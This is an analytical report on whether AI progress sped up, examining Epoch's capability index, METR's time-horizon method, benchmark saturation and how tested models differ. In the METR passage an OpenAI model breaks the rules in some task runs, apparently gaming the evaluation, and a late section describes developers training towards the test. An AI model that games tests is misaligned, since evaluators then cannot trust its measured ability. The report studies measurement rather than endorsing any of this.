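More frequent releases can make steady progress look faster. Suppose a company's best internal model gains 10 points a year. With one release a year, its best public model is on average 5 points behind the internal one. With monthly releases, it is about 0.4 points behind. In the year the company switches from yearly to monthly releases, its best public model gains roughly 4.6 points on top of the usual 10, even though research is no faster. This extra gain happens only once, so it cannot keep the trend steeper for two years.

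There is also a problem of weight, because a fit that treats every release equally gives more influence to busy periods. Epoch AI guarded against both effects by preparing the data in four ways:

- models that set a record on release
- all the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record
- the best score available on each day
- a daily series that rises evenly from one record to the next

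All four gave the same broad conclusions. The even daily series matters most here because it spreads each gain over the time since the previous record. Dropping a single data point, or a tenth of the days in a daily series, sometimes changed which curve came first, and the researchers reported every curve that came first in any of these checks.

### How much of the contrast comes from GPT-4?

In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI put the pace at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. It classed every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven it listed, and every later model as reasoning. This mislabels a few, such as GPT-4.1, but the fit includes only models that set a record within their group, and GPT-4.1 did not.

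The non-reasoning trend of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4. The line is fitted to ten models, and the other nine all date from the twelve months after February 2024. Refitting it to those nine gives about 11 points a year. GPT-4 flattens the line because it is much older than the others, which gives it high leverage, and its score was unusually high for its date.

Neither figure is quite right. Leaving out GPT-4 starts the window at the end of a long pause, which makes any trend look steep. But the non-reasoning models of 2024 were clearly improving much faster than 6 points a year, so part of the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models is really a difference between 2023 and 2024. Progress had sped up before o1 arrived, possibly because companies were already using reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. In this method, a model attempts a problem, a program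 checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from June 2024, was so good at software work for its time that outsiders suspected it had been trained this way.

Epoch AI's researchers don't claim a single cause either. Over the same few months, companies began to use more reinforcement learning, to spend more computing on each answer, and to release models that write out their reasoning. A chart of scores over time cannot separate the effects of these changes. Comparing related models helps more. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scores 133.1 on the ECI. DeepSeek-R1, which the company made by training V3's base model to reason, scores 139.7. That 6.6-point gap equals a year of progress at the non-reasoning rate, so the 25 days between the two releases cannot explain it.

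### Did ability rise faster?

A faster rise in scores doesn't necessarily mean that ability grew faster, because the tests also changed. Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is why the ECI combines many of them. Its 2022 and 2026 scores are therefore based largely on different tests. Lewis argued in August 2026 that the change in tests could have produced the bend in the trend even if the pace of progress stayed the same.

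The argument starts from the formula behind the index:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The benchmark's discrimination, α_b, sets how steeply scores rise near that difficulty. Epoch AI says that benchmarks with steep curves saturate quickly, while those with shallow curves can distinguish between models over a wider range. Epoch AI counts 41 benchmarks in the index and compares their difficulty using models tested on more than one.

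Lewis's first premise is that this formula determines the spacing of the scores. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart. That distance depends on the logistic curve, and another S-shaped curve could fit the same results about as well but put the models a different distance apart. Lewis accepts that a different curve would change only the fine detail of the ECI chart.

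The second premise is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, shifted along the scale and stretched by α. Real benchmarks fit this shape only approximately, some better than others. Without this assumption, the results determine only the order of the models, which is not enough to show whether progress sped up.

The third premise concerns which benchmarks exist. Designers write tests that can separate the models of their day, and since 2024 they have written many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 on have about 1.5 times the average discrimination of earlier ones, or about 2 times without a penalty that keeps the fitted α values from spreading too far apart. If new tests favour new models, the formula counts this partly as higher discrimination for the tests and partly as higher capability for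 the models, which bends the line upwards.

The fourth premise extends the argument to METR. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with much longer ones, and its formula has the same logistic shape, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. A long task is roughly a chain of short steps that must all succeed. If a model's success rate per step rises from 95% to 98%, its chance of completing 20 steps in a row rises from 36% to 67%. Longer tasks would therefore distinguish more sharply between models, and steady progress would look faster once models had moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

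If all four premises hold, the ECI and METR's series have the same distortion, so their agreement on 2024 isn't independent confirmation. Lewis adds that WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with rather low discrimination, which fits this explanation. Lewis describes the whole case as far from conclusive.

### Weighing the two explanations

Higher discrimination in newer tests would not by itself create a bend in the trend. The formula gives each benchmark its own discrimination parameter, α, so the fit corrects for the difference if the logistic assumption is right. Lewis's argument requires that the newer tests also measure a different mix of skills or follow curves of another shape. The 1.5-fold difference in discrimination is consistent with this, but it would also appear if designers had become better at writing tests.

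For METR, the timing is inconclusive. Lewis puts the boundary between short and long tasks at about 25% of the total score. In METR's original results, GPT-3.5 averaged 21% and GPT-4 averaged 36%, so the frontier passed that point by March 2023, a year before most estimates of the bend. But if every task counts equally, the boundary is at 39%, because 66 of the original 170 tasks were very short. The best average score was 40% in November 2023 and reached 48% in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so by this measure the frontier moved past the short tasks at almost exactly the time the trend bent.

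The WeirdML results don't settle whether AI progress sped up in 2024, because people on both sides can explain them. Epoch AI points out that the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest break in the trend. The comparison of DeepSeek's two models shows that reasoning training raises scores on a fixed set of tests, but not that the tests weigh reasoning fairly against everything else people want from AI.

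Some further checks would give different results under the two explanations.

| Check | If models sped up | If the tests changed |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the ECI using only benchmarks with similar discrimination | The bend stays | The bend shrinks |
| Refit METR's trend on the longer tasks only, with models from 2023 on | The bend in 2024 stays | The bend mostly disappears |
| Build an index from sharply discriminating tests in fields that companies have not targeted | Little or no bend | A clear bend |
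| Build an index from coding tests with low discrimination, and give the models full tools | A clear bend | Little or no bend |

The last two checks matter most because WeirdML has low discrimination and is also untargeted, so it can't separate the explanations. Lewis expects longer tasks to give a steeper line, and cites as support the somewhat faster growth that Kwa and colleagues found when they excluded the very short tasks. That result doesn't show whether a second bend appears in 2024 among the longer tasks.

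Another approach is to score models against the standard expected of human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmark scores can be a poor guide to useful ability: designers often calibrate tests to separate new models from old ones rather than to compare them with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the test. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the leaders in October 2026, averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch's regular work, such as graphic design and research planning. AI failed every task in an earlier, smaller trial at Epoch, but the two trials used different tasks and scoring, so they don't form a trend. If models from 2023 on were scored on the later trial's tasks, a bend in those scores would be much better evidence about ability than a bend in the ECI.

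AI models probably improved faster in mathematics and programming in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. The evidence is that the forecasts held up on later data, the result held under four ways of preparing the data, and companies changed their training at about the right time in a way that should help most in those fields. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. Part of the ECI's doubling comes from the long pause after GPT-4, and an unknown part may come from the change in tests. There is hardly any evidence of a speed-up in fields where answers can't be checked automatically.

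### Will the faster pace last?

A one-off jump and a steeper slope affect a forecast very differently. The record jumped almost five points with the first reasoning models, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate, but that doesn't imply another jump. The steeper slope will continue only as long as its causes do, and one of them, spending on each answer, may not keep growing at the same rate.

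The record score followed its trend line for almost two years after September 2024, then became uneven. Epoch AI projected its reasoning trend forward from data collected on 1 September 2026, when Claude Fable 5's record of 162.5 had stood for nearly three months and was about three points below the line. The projection for 12 November was 168.0, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, up from the previous record of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. That is six points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend, and just inside the interval.

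From June to November the record therefore rose at about 27 points a year, twice the trend. This is not enough to conclude that progress accelerated a second time, because the window is only five months long, starts just before a pause, and ends on an unusually high point. The method behind the scores has also changed. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the index with better-justified uncertainty estimates. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026), published a week after Fable 5.2's release, points out a weakness at the top of the scale.

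The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability, and the analyst has to clip it to a slightly lower value. If α is 1, a score of 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Evidence from other benchmarks limits the effect of the choice of value, but the choice matters most for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores. These are also the newest models, so they have high leverage.

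Similar questions came up in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model seemed far ahead of its predecessors. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compared two indexes. Outside estimates put Mythos on trend on the ECI, while Anthropic's own index showed about six months of progress in two. A commenter replied that both figures came from Anthropic's data, which somebody had converted to the ECI's scale for the first comparison. Todd considered four explanations:

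- a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals
- an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't repeat
- general skills at long tasks that make further progress easier
- AI that was already speeding up AI research

Todd found the first two most plausible. Either would bring the pace back to its earlier trend, while the other two would keep it high or raise it further.

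The evidence that AI is speeding up research has grown stronger since then. Todd relied on an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Todd reckoned this would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times, because research also needs computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR now puts the speed-up of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as three. If METR is right, this speed-up could sustain the pace of late 2026. It is a different cause from those behind the 2024 bend, so a forecast that extends the line fitted since 2024 would be too low. If the recent scores instead come from one large training run, that line could be about right, and a line fitted to the last five months would be much too steep.

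## What happens to a trend when the test runs out or is replaced?

In the ECI, the problem with perfect scores starts well before any model reaches 100%. Near the top of a test, the same improvement in a model adds fewer points to its score. This ceiling effect makes steady progress look like a slowdown. Researchers eventually replace the test with a harder one, and the trend then depends on how they join the two series of scores.

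### Why scores flatten near the top

Suppose a company releases six models, and each has twice the previous model's odds of answering a question correctly. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so odds of 4 mean a score of 80%.

| Model | Odds of success | Score | Score if 5% of questions are faulty | Odds implied by that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 48% | 0.9 |
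| 2 | 2 | 67% | 63% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 80% | 76% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 89% | 84% | 5.4 |
| 5 | 16 | 94% | 89% | 8.4 |
| 6 | 32 | 97% | 92% | 11.7 |

The scores rise by 17 points, then 13, 9, 5 and 3. Progress seems to be slowing if you look only at the scores, but each model has twice the odds of success of the one before. Plotting the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) shows this steady improvement, because each doubling adds the same amount. The logistic curve behind the ECI and METR's time horizons makes the same conversion.

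Log-odds can't correct for faulty questions. In the last two columns, one question in twenty has a wrong answer key, so no model can score above 95%, and the log-odds flatten out too. The last doubling of the true odds raises the measured odds by only 38%. Analysts can build this limit into the formula if they know how many questions are faulty, but few know the exact number. METR mentions broken tasks as one reason it publishes no time horizon at 99% success.

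Random error in the log-odds also grows as scores approach 100%. On a test with 100 questions, the standard error, measured in doublings of the odds, is about 0.3 for a model that scores 50%, 0.6 for one that scores 94%, and almost 1.5 for one that scores 99%. At 99%, one more wrong answer roughly halves the odds.

Equal steps in log-odds also need not matter equally to people. Lewis gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where any success would be transformative and a higher success rate would add comparatively little.

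### How quickly tests wear out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5% at its launch in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The odds of success rose about 770-fold, or 9.6 doublings, in 14 months. This trend can't be used to predict the next 14 months, because scores have almost no room left to rise.

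ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took the lead with 30.2% on 24 July. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup in November, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes.

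Both gains took roughly four months. Progress sped up in percentage points, from a gain of about 30 to a gain of 40, but slowed in log-odds, from at least 5.4 doublings of the odds to 2.5. Whether progress on ARC-AGI-3 is speeding up or slowing down therefore depends on the scale, and the scores don't determine which scale is right. The first gain is also hard to measure on either scale, because models that score near zero, like those near the maximum, can differ greatly in ability but little in score.

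Short-lived tests are a particular problem for forecasters. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the AI of 2027, because nobody has yet built benchmarks hard enough to challenge it. METR's scale, which measures tasks by how long they take humans, avoids this problem only while METR has tasks hard enough to challenge the latest models.

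### How METR computes a time horizon

METR gives each model its own logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, and σ is the logistic curve introduced with the ECI. The slope β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

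If t equals h, the odds of success are 1, or a 50% chance. With a β of 1, doubling the task length halves the odds. METR finds the h and β that make a model's successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that no family dominates.

The same curve gives an 80% time horizon, the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1. This horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), so it is much shorter than h when the curve is shallow. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from the October 2026 version of METR's data file. The slopes in this table follow from the two horizons.

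| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 | 49 minutes | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 | 70 minutes | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 3.9 to 11.6 | 90 minutes | 0.96 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55.1 | 3.1 hours | 0.80 |

Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. Its lead on METR's main measure, the 50% horizon, therefore depends on how slowly its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the data include little evidence of how it does on the longest tasks.

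### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon h well, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than h. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. For a model with a horizon of about 17 hours, nearly all the evidence comes from tasks the model usually completes, so the formula has to extrapolate to the task length at which the model would fail half the time.

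A month after METR enlarged the suite, METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* described the new version as "nearly saturated". Cotra noted that Opus 4.6 could, at least some of the time, complete 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take more than eight hours. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

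On 8 May METR added Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The upper end of the interval around the model's estimate is 6.5 times the lower end, a gap equal to almost a year of progress at the pace since 2023.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that METR's intervals are too wide to distinguish models that are obviously different. Its example is GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose intervals overlap even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better. This is a fair criticism of single points on the chart, but overlapping intervals are a poor way to compare two models that took the same test. If the tasks happen to be easy, both models' horizons are overestimated, so the difference between them is more certain than either horizon. This shared error helps the comparison less at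 the top of the suite, where a few long tasks determine the result.

Estimates can become weak when a test runs out, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026. METR (2026) calculated three time horizons for the model by scoring the runs in which it broke the rules in three ways. Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval is so wide because leaving out the disputed runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

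### How much the analysis matters near the edge

In March 2026 METR published a note on how much its results depend on choices in the analysis. It had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, where regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values, had made every curve slightly too shallow.

Lowering β lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon and shortens a weak model's. Suppose a strong model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, and nearly all its data come from tasks about that long or shorter. Its 50% horizon is 8 hours with a β of 1 and 11.3 hours with a β of 0.8, because a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%. If a weak model completes 20% of two-minute tasks, the same change shortens its horizon from 30 seconds to 21. The mistake therefore made old models look worse and new ones look better, which exaggerated growth.

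The correction cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0. The trend changed much less. METR's doubling time since 2023 was 131 days in January and 129 days in the October data file. The later figure probably also reflects models added in between, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

The curve's shape causes a related problem with very easy tasks. Models occasionally fail tasks that take people a minute or two, for reasons that have little to do with length. Such failures are extremely improbable under the logistic curve, so fitting them flattens the whole curve. METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones.

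METR then tried other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2. METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope (β) for every model predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this curve beats METR's usual one on eleven of twelve measures of accuracy, and improved on it with a shared curve that can bend. If all models share a slope, a model can't gain a longer horizon just because the data happen to give it a shallow curve.

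#### A handful of tasks

About 15% of the suite is public, and developers could in principle train on it. METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Four public tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, account for almost all of the difference. Opus 4.5 succeeded on them 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 was also strong on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so its successes probably reflect real ability. Even so, four tasks out of 228 changed the leading model's time horizon by about five hours.

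The private tasks change the apparent pace even more. The time horizon rose from 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6 in 73 days, which implies a doubling every 56 days. If Opus 4.5's horizon hardly changes on the private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes on them implies a doubling about every 130 days, the same as the trend since 2023.

#### Uncertain task lengths

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When it has no valid timing, it uses researchers' estimates, and it thinks 80% of those fall within a factor of four.

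Random errors in recorded times make the longest tasks look longer, on average, than they are. A task that really takes six hours may have a recorded time of 16 because the people who tried it were slow. Tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to have errors of this kind, so a model that completes these tasks gets credit for more than it did. METR found that capping task times at eight hours cut recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

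A second method, SIMEX, adds artificial noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizons respond, and extends the relationship back to zero noise. It reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes but had little effect on models before Opus 4.5. On the private tasks alone, it gave 5 hours 20 minutes. METR warns against relying on these exact figures and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from nothing to 60%.

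Most of the changes in METR's note shorten recent horizons, but ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, lengthens horizons by 28 to 47%. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis. The choice of tasks often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, and the published intervals include this uncertainty.

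These findings weaken conclusions from the newest point much more than conclusions from the whole series. If Opus 4.5's horizon in the January series were half as long as METR measured, the doubling time since 2024 would be about 99 days instead of 88.6. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, however, was above the projection from every start date, while its horizon on the private tasks is near the slowest projection, 7 hours. Opus 4.6 therefore adds little to the case that progress sped up again in early 2026.

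### What happens when tasks change

When METR moved from version 1 of its suite to version 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the wording or the human time of 53 others. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This made the upper end more precise: the top of Opus 4.5's interval had been 4.4 times its estimated horizon and was now 2.3 times. The horizons of the seven models in METR's comparison changed like this:

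| Model | Version 1 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates for both older models fell and those for all five newer models rose, so the trend line became steeper. METR's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so the measured growth rate rose by 26%.

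METR fitted those two lines to somewhat different sets of models, because it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite. This did not cause the change in doubling time, since a line through just the seven models in the table gives about 174 days on version 1 and 138 on version 1.1, the same proportional drop as between the two original lines. The change of testing software also explains little of the drop, so most of it comes from the tasks.

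METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The new doubling time is just above 129 days, the lower end of the interval for the old one. That interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of the 228 tasks were in both versions, so the doubling time should have changed less than it did.

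The figures of 131 and 165 days each describe progress on a different mixture of tasks, so we can't say that 131 is correct and 165 was wrong. A forecast made from METR's chart is uncertain by at least the difference between them, and more testing on one suite won't reveal that uncertainty.

### Linking an old test to a new one

When psychologists revise an intelligence test, they give both versions to the same people to make the scores comparable. AI researchers can do this by running the same models on the old and new tests. If those models score 20% lower on the new test, the analyst multiplies new scores by 1.25 to continue the old series.

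The conversion factor has its own error, which carries over to every score converted with it. Testing more models on the new suite doesn't reduce this error, because the error shifts all their converted scores in the same direction. The series therefore jumps where the old and new suites join, which changes the slope of any trend line fitted across that point.

A single conversion factor can be misleading. Across METR's seven models, the geometric mean horizon is only 4% shorter on version 1.1 than on version 1, but it is 48% shorter for the two GPT-4 models and 23% longer for the five models from 2025. Computing the factor from one group instead of the other changes the converted scores by 1.2 doublings, or more than five months of progress at the pace since 2023.

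A better link lets the conversion between old and new scores vary with a model's strength, but this requires more models, covering the full range. Old models also become unavailable. METR could run o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks only because it did so before their developer withdrew them.

METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which amounts to assuming that the new test would give the same values. If these three horizons had fallen by as much as those of the GPT-4 models, the doubling time since 2019 would be roughly 175 to 185 days instead of 196.5. The true effect is probably smaller, because the early horizons depend mainly on very short tasks, which METR kept. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed between the two versions, but this is only weak evidence that the long-run trend is robust, because its three oldest points were held fixed.

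Linking different kinds of measure is riskier still. The extrapolations that Naam criticised came from converting ECI scores into METR's time horizons. Since 2024, METR's horizons have doubled about four times a year while the ECI record has risen by about 15.5 points a year, so one ECI point corresponds to roughly 0.27 doublings. At that rate, a model 20 points above the last one with a reliable time horizon would have a horizon 40 times as long. If the true rate is 20% lower, at 0.21 doublings a point, the horizon would be only 19 times as long, and the gap between the two estimates widens the further the trend is extrapolated.

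### What METR has published since May 2026

METR has not replaced its old suite with a single new one. By August 2026 its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without a time horizon. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR combined six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and information from AI companies about how they use agents internally. It judged that the companies' best internal models probably had 50% time horizons of 16 hours or more.

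One of the benchmarks was MirrorCode, which METR built with Epoch AI. An agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, agents completed some tasks estimated at weeks of human work. On the old suite, models from the same period had horizons of about 12 to 17 hours. Rewriting a program is unusually easy to check, because the agent can compare its version's output with the original's. Continuing the old chart with MirrorCode results would therefore produce a jump that came mostly from the change in the kind of task.

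The Decoder describes the expenditure horizon, another new METR measure, as a way to calculate when AI agents become more expensive than people. A model could improve on this measure by wasting fewer steps, even if it couldn't complete longer tasks, so the measure can't continue the old trend either.

The nearest replacement is the update Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026, which has much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week. The doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

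The new suite's doubling time is between the old suite's doubling times since 2023 and since 2024, which gives some reassurance that the earlier trend wasn't peculiar to one set of tasks. The level of the new results also fits that trend. GPT-6 Astra was available by September 2026, and projections from Opus 4.5 to the middle of that month give time horizons of about 15 hours with the doubling time since 2019, 25 hours with the one since 2023, and 54 hours with the one since 2024. A time horizon of a 40-hour working week would favour the faster rates. But the projections and the 40 hours come from different suites, and a conversion factor of 1.5 between them would be enough to change which projection is closest.

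Models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, give a more reliable conversion factor because their horizons are well inside the old suite's range. Models that came closest to its limit, such as Mythos Preview, have old horizons that are uncertain by a factor of several and may well be too long. If they are too long and the new suite measures the same models correctly, joining the two series without a conversion would make progress seem to slow down in 2026. Converting the new scores to match the old ones would carry the overestimate into every later model's score.

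Open-ended tasks have the opposite problem from saturated ones, with scores too low to show a trend. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. This is evidence that judgment lags behind coding, but when every model scores zero, the test cannot show whether the next models are close to producing a useful evaluation or years away.

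## What else changes between one tested model and the next?

Two models on the same chart can differ in more than ability, even when the tasks stay the same and remain hard enough. Testers may have run them with different software or budgets. The newer model's developer may have trained it on similar tasks. And the chart includes only models that somebody chose to test. Such differences distort a trend when they favour either newer or older models.

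### Agent software and safeguards

Agent software, often called a scaffold, can suit some models better than others. METR compared five models' scores on Vivaria and Inspect task by task. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria, and METR concluded that the scaffold, including its prompts, affected these two models. The other three showed no significant difference, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon was 122 minutes on Vivaria and 164 on Inspect.

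GPT-4o's measured time horizon was 35% shorter on Inspect than on Vivaria, while Claude Opus 4.5's was 7% shorter. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, horizons doubled every 113 days on Vivaria and every 102 days on Inspect. The choice of start date has a much larger effect on the doubling time. METR could measure the difference between the systems only because it ran the same models on both before switching. People who combine several testers' results in one chart usually have no such overlap.

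Safeguards are a newer source of differences. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has extra filters that pass some requests about biology and cybersecurity to an older model. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) says the cybersecurity filters caused the loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

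Testers disagree on how to score such cases. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers as Fable 5's, while Vals AI published one set of scores with those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on another test, Agents' Last Exam. A trend line through Fable's scores therefore depends on the scoring rule, and an analyst should apply the same rule to every model in the series.

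### Money spent per task

METR gives models enough tokens (the units of text they read and write) for their success rate to level off. Its time horizons therefore measure the best a model can do, however many tokens it uses. If newer models need more and more computing power to reach their best performance, part of the trend comes from higher spending on computing.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) used a METR chart of time horizon against cost to estimate what models cost per hour of human work. Ord divided the budget a model needed to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon. At its full horizon of about 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Hourly costs tended to be higher for models with longer horizons, and Ord concluded that unsustainable spending partly drives METR's trend. Ord called the evidence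 moderate and warned that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from the prices of an older one.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks cost more for people too, so higher spending on computing power does not by itself show that spending causes the trend. Spending is a confounder only if the cost of running the model rises as a share of what a person would cost for the same task.

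A later reanalysis of METR's runs estimated each run's cost from its token count and public prices. For successful runs on tasks near a model's 50% horizon, the typical cost was about 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend across models. The analyst then counted a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of the human cost. Horizons since 2024 doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the limit was a quarter of the human cost, a thirty-second of it, or there was no limit.

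The two analyses disagree because Ord's budget has to cover the most expensive tasks that lengthen the horizon, and many of these are several times longer than the horizon. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The reanalysis is the better test of the trend because it holds the cost share fixed. Its weaknesses are that models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, and that the scaffolds differed between models.

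The reanalysis also predates the most expensive models. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate and cost $838 per solved task, while the cheapest model cost $19. The first hour of work accounted for 58% of the solved tasks and 18% of the spending, and the third hour for 21% of the solved tasks and 51% of the spending. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 0.790 at $89.90 a task and GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50, so a chart of record scores would show only the Claude result.

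In a July review of ability measures, METR (2026) set out several remedies, each with a cost:

- Comparing scores at a fixed budget undervalues models that keep improving when they can spend more.
- Comparing scores where they level off fails if they never do.
- Comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score gives no figure for a model that can't reach it.

The review also quotes McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks more reliably, and less by using tokens more efficiently. A bigger budget would therefore not have made the older models match the newer ones. The most informative remedy is to plot the trend at several budgets, as the reanalysis did. METR has data that would allow this for one optimisation task, on which it let six models spend up to $10,000 each, according to The Decoder.

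### Training towards the test

In late 2025 a critic on the forum LessWrong explained how a developer could game METR's chart. Leading models' horizons were then between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. Most came from HCAST, a collection with a published description of every task, and many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A developer could make or buy similar training material, and solving even one or two more tasks would lengthen the horizon noticeably. This could happen without any intent to cheat, because companies already train heavily on these skills for commercial reasons.

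Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how much a few tasks can matter. It completed about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and METR put its horizon at 59 minutes. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the critic suspected that Anthropic had avoided training on cybersecurity for safety reasons.

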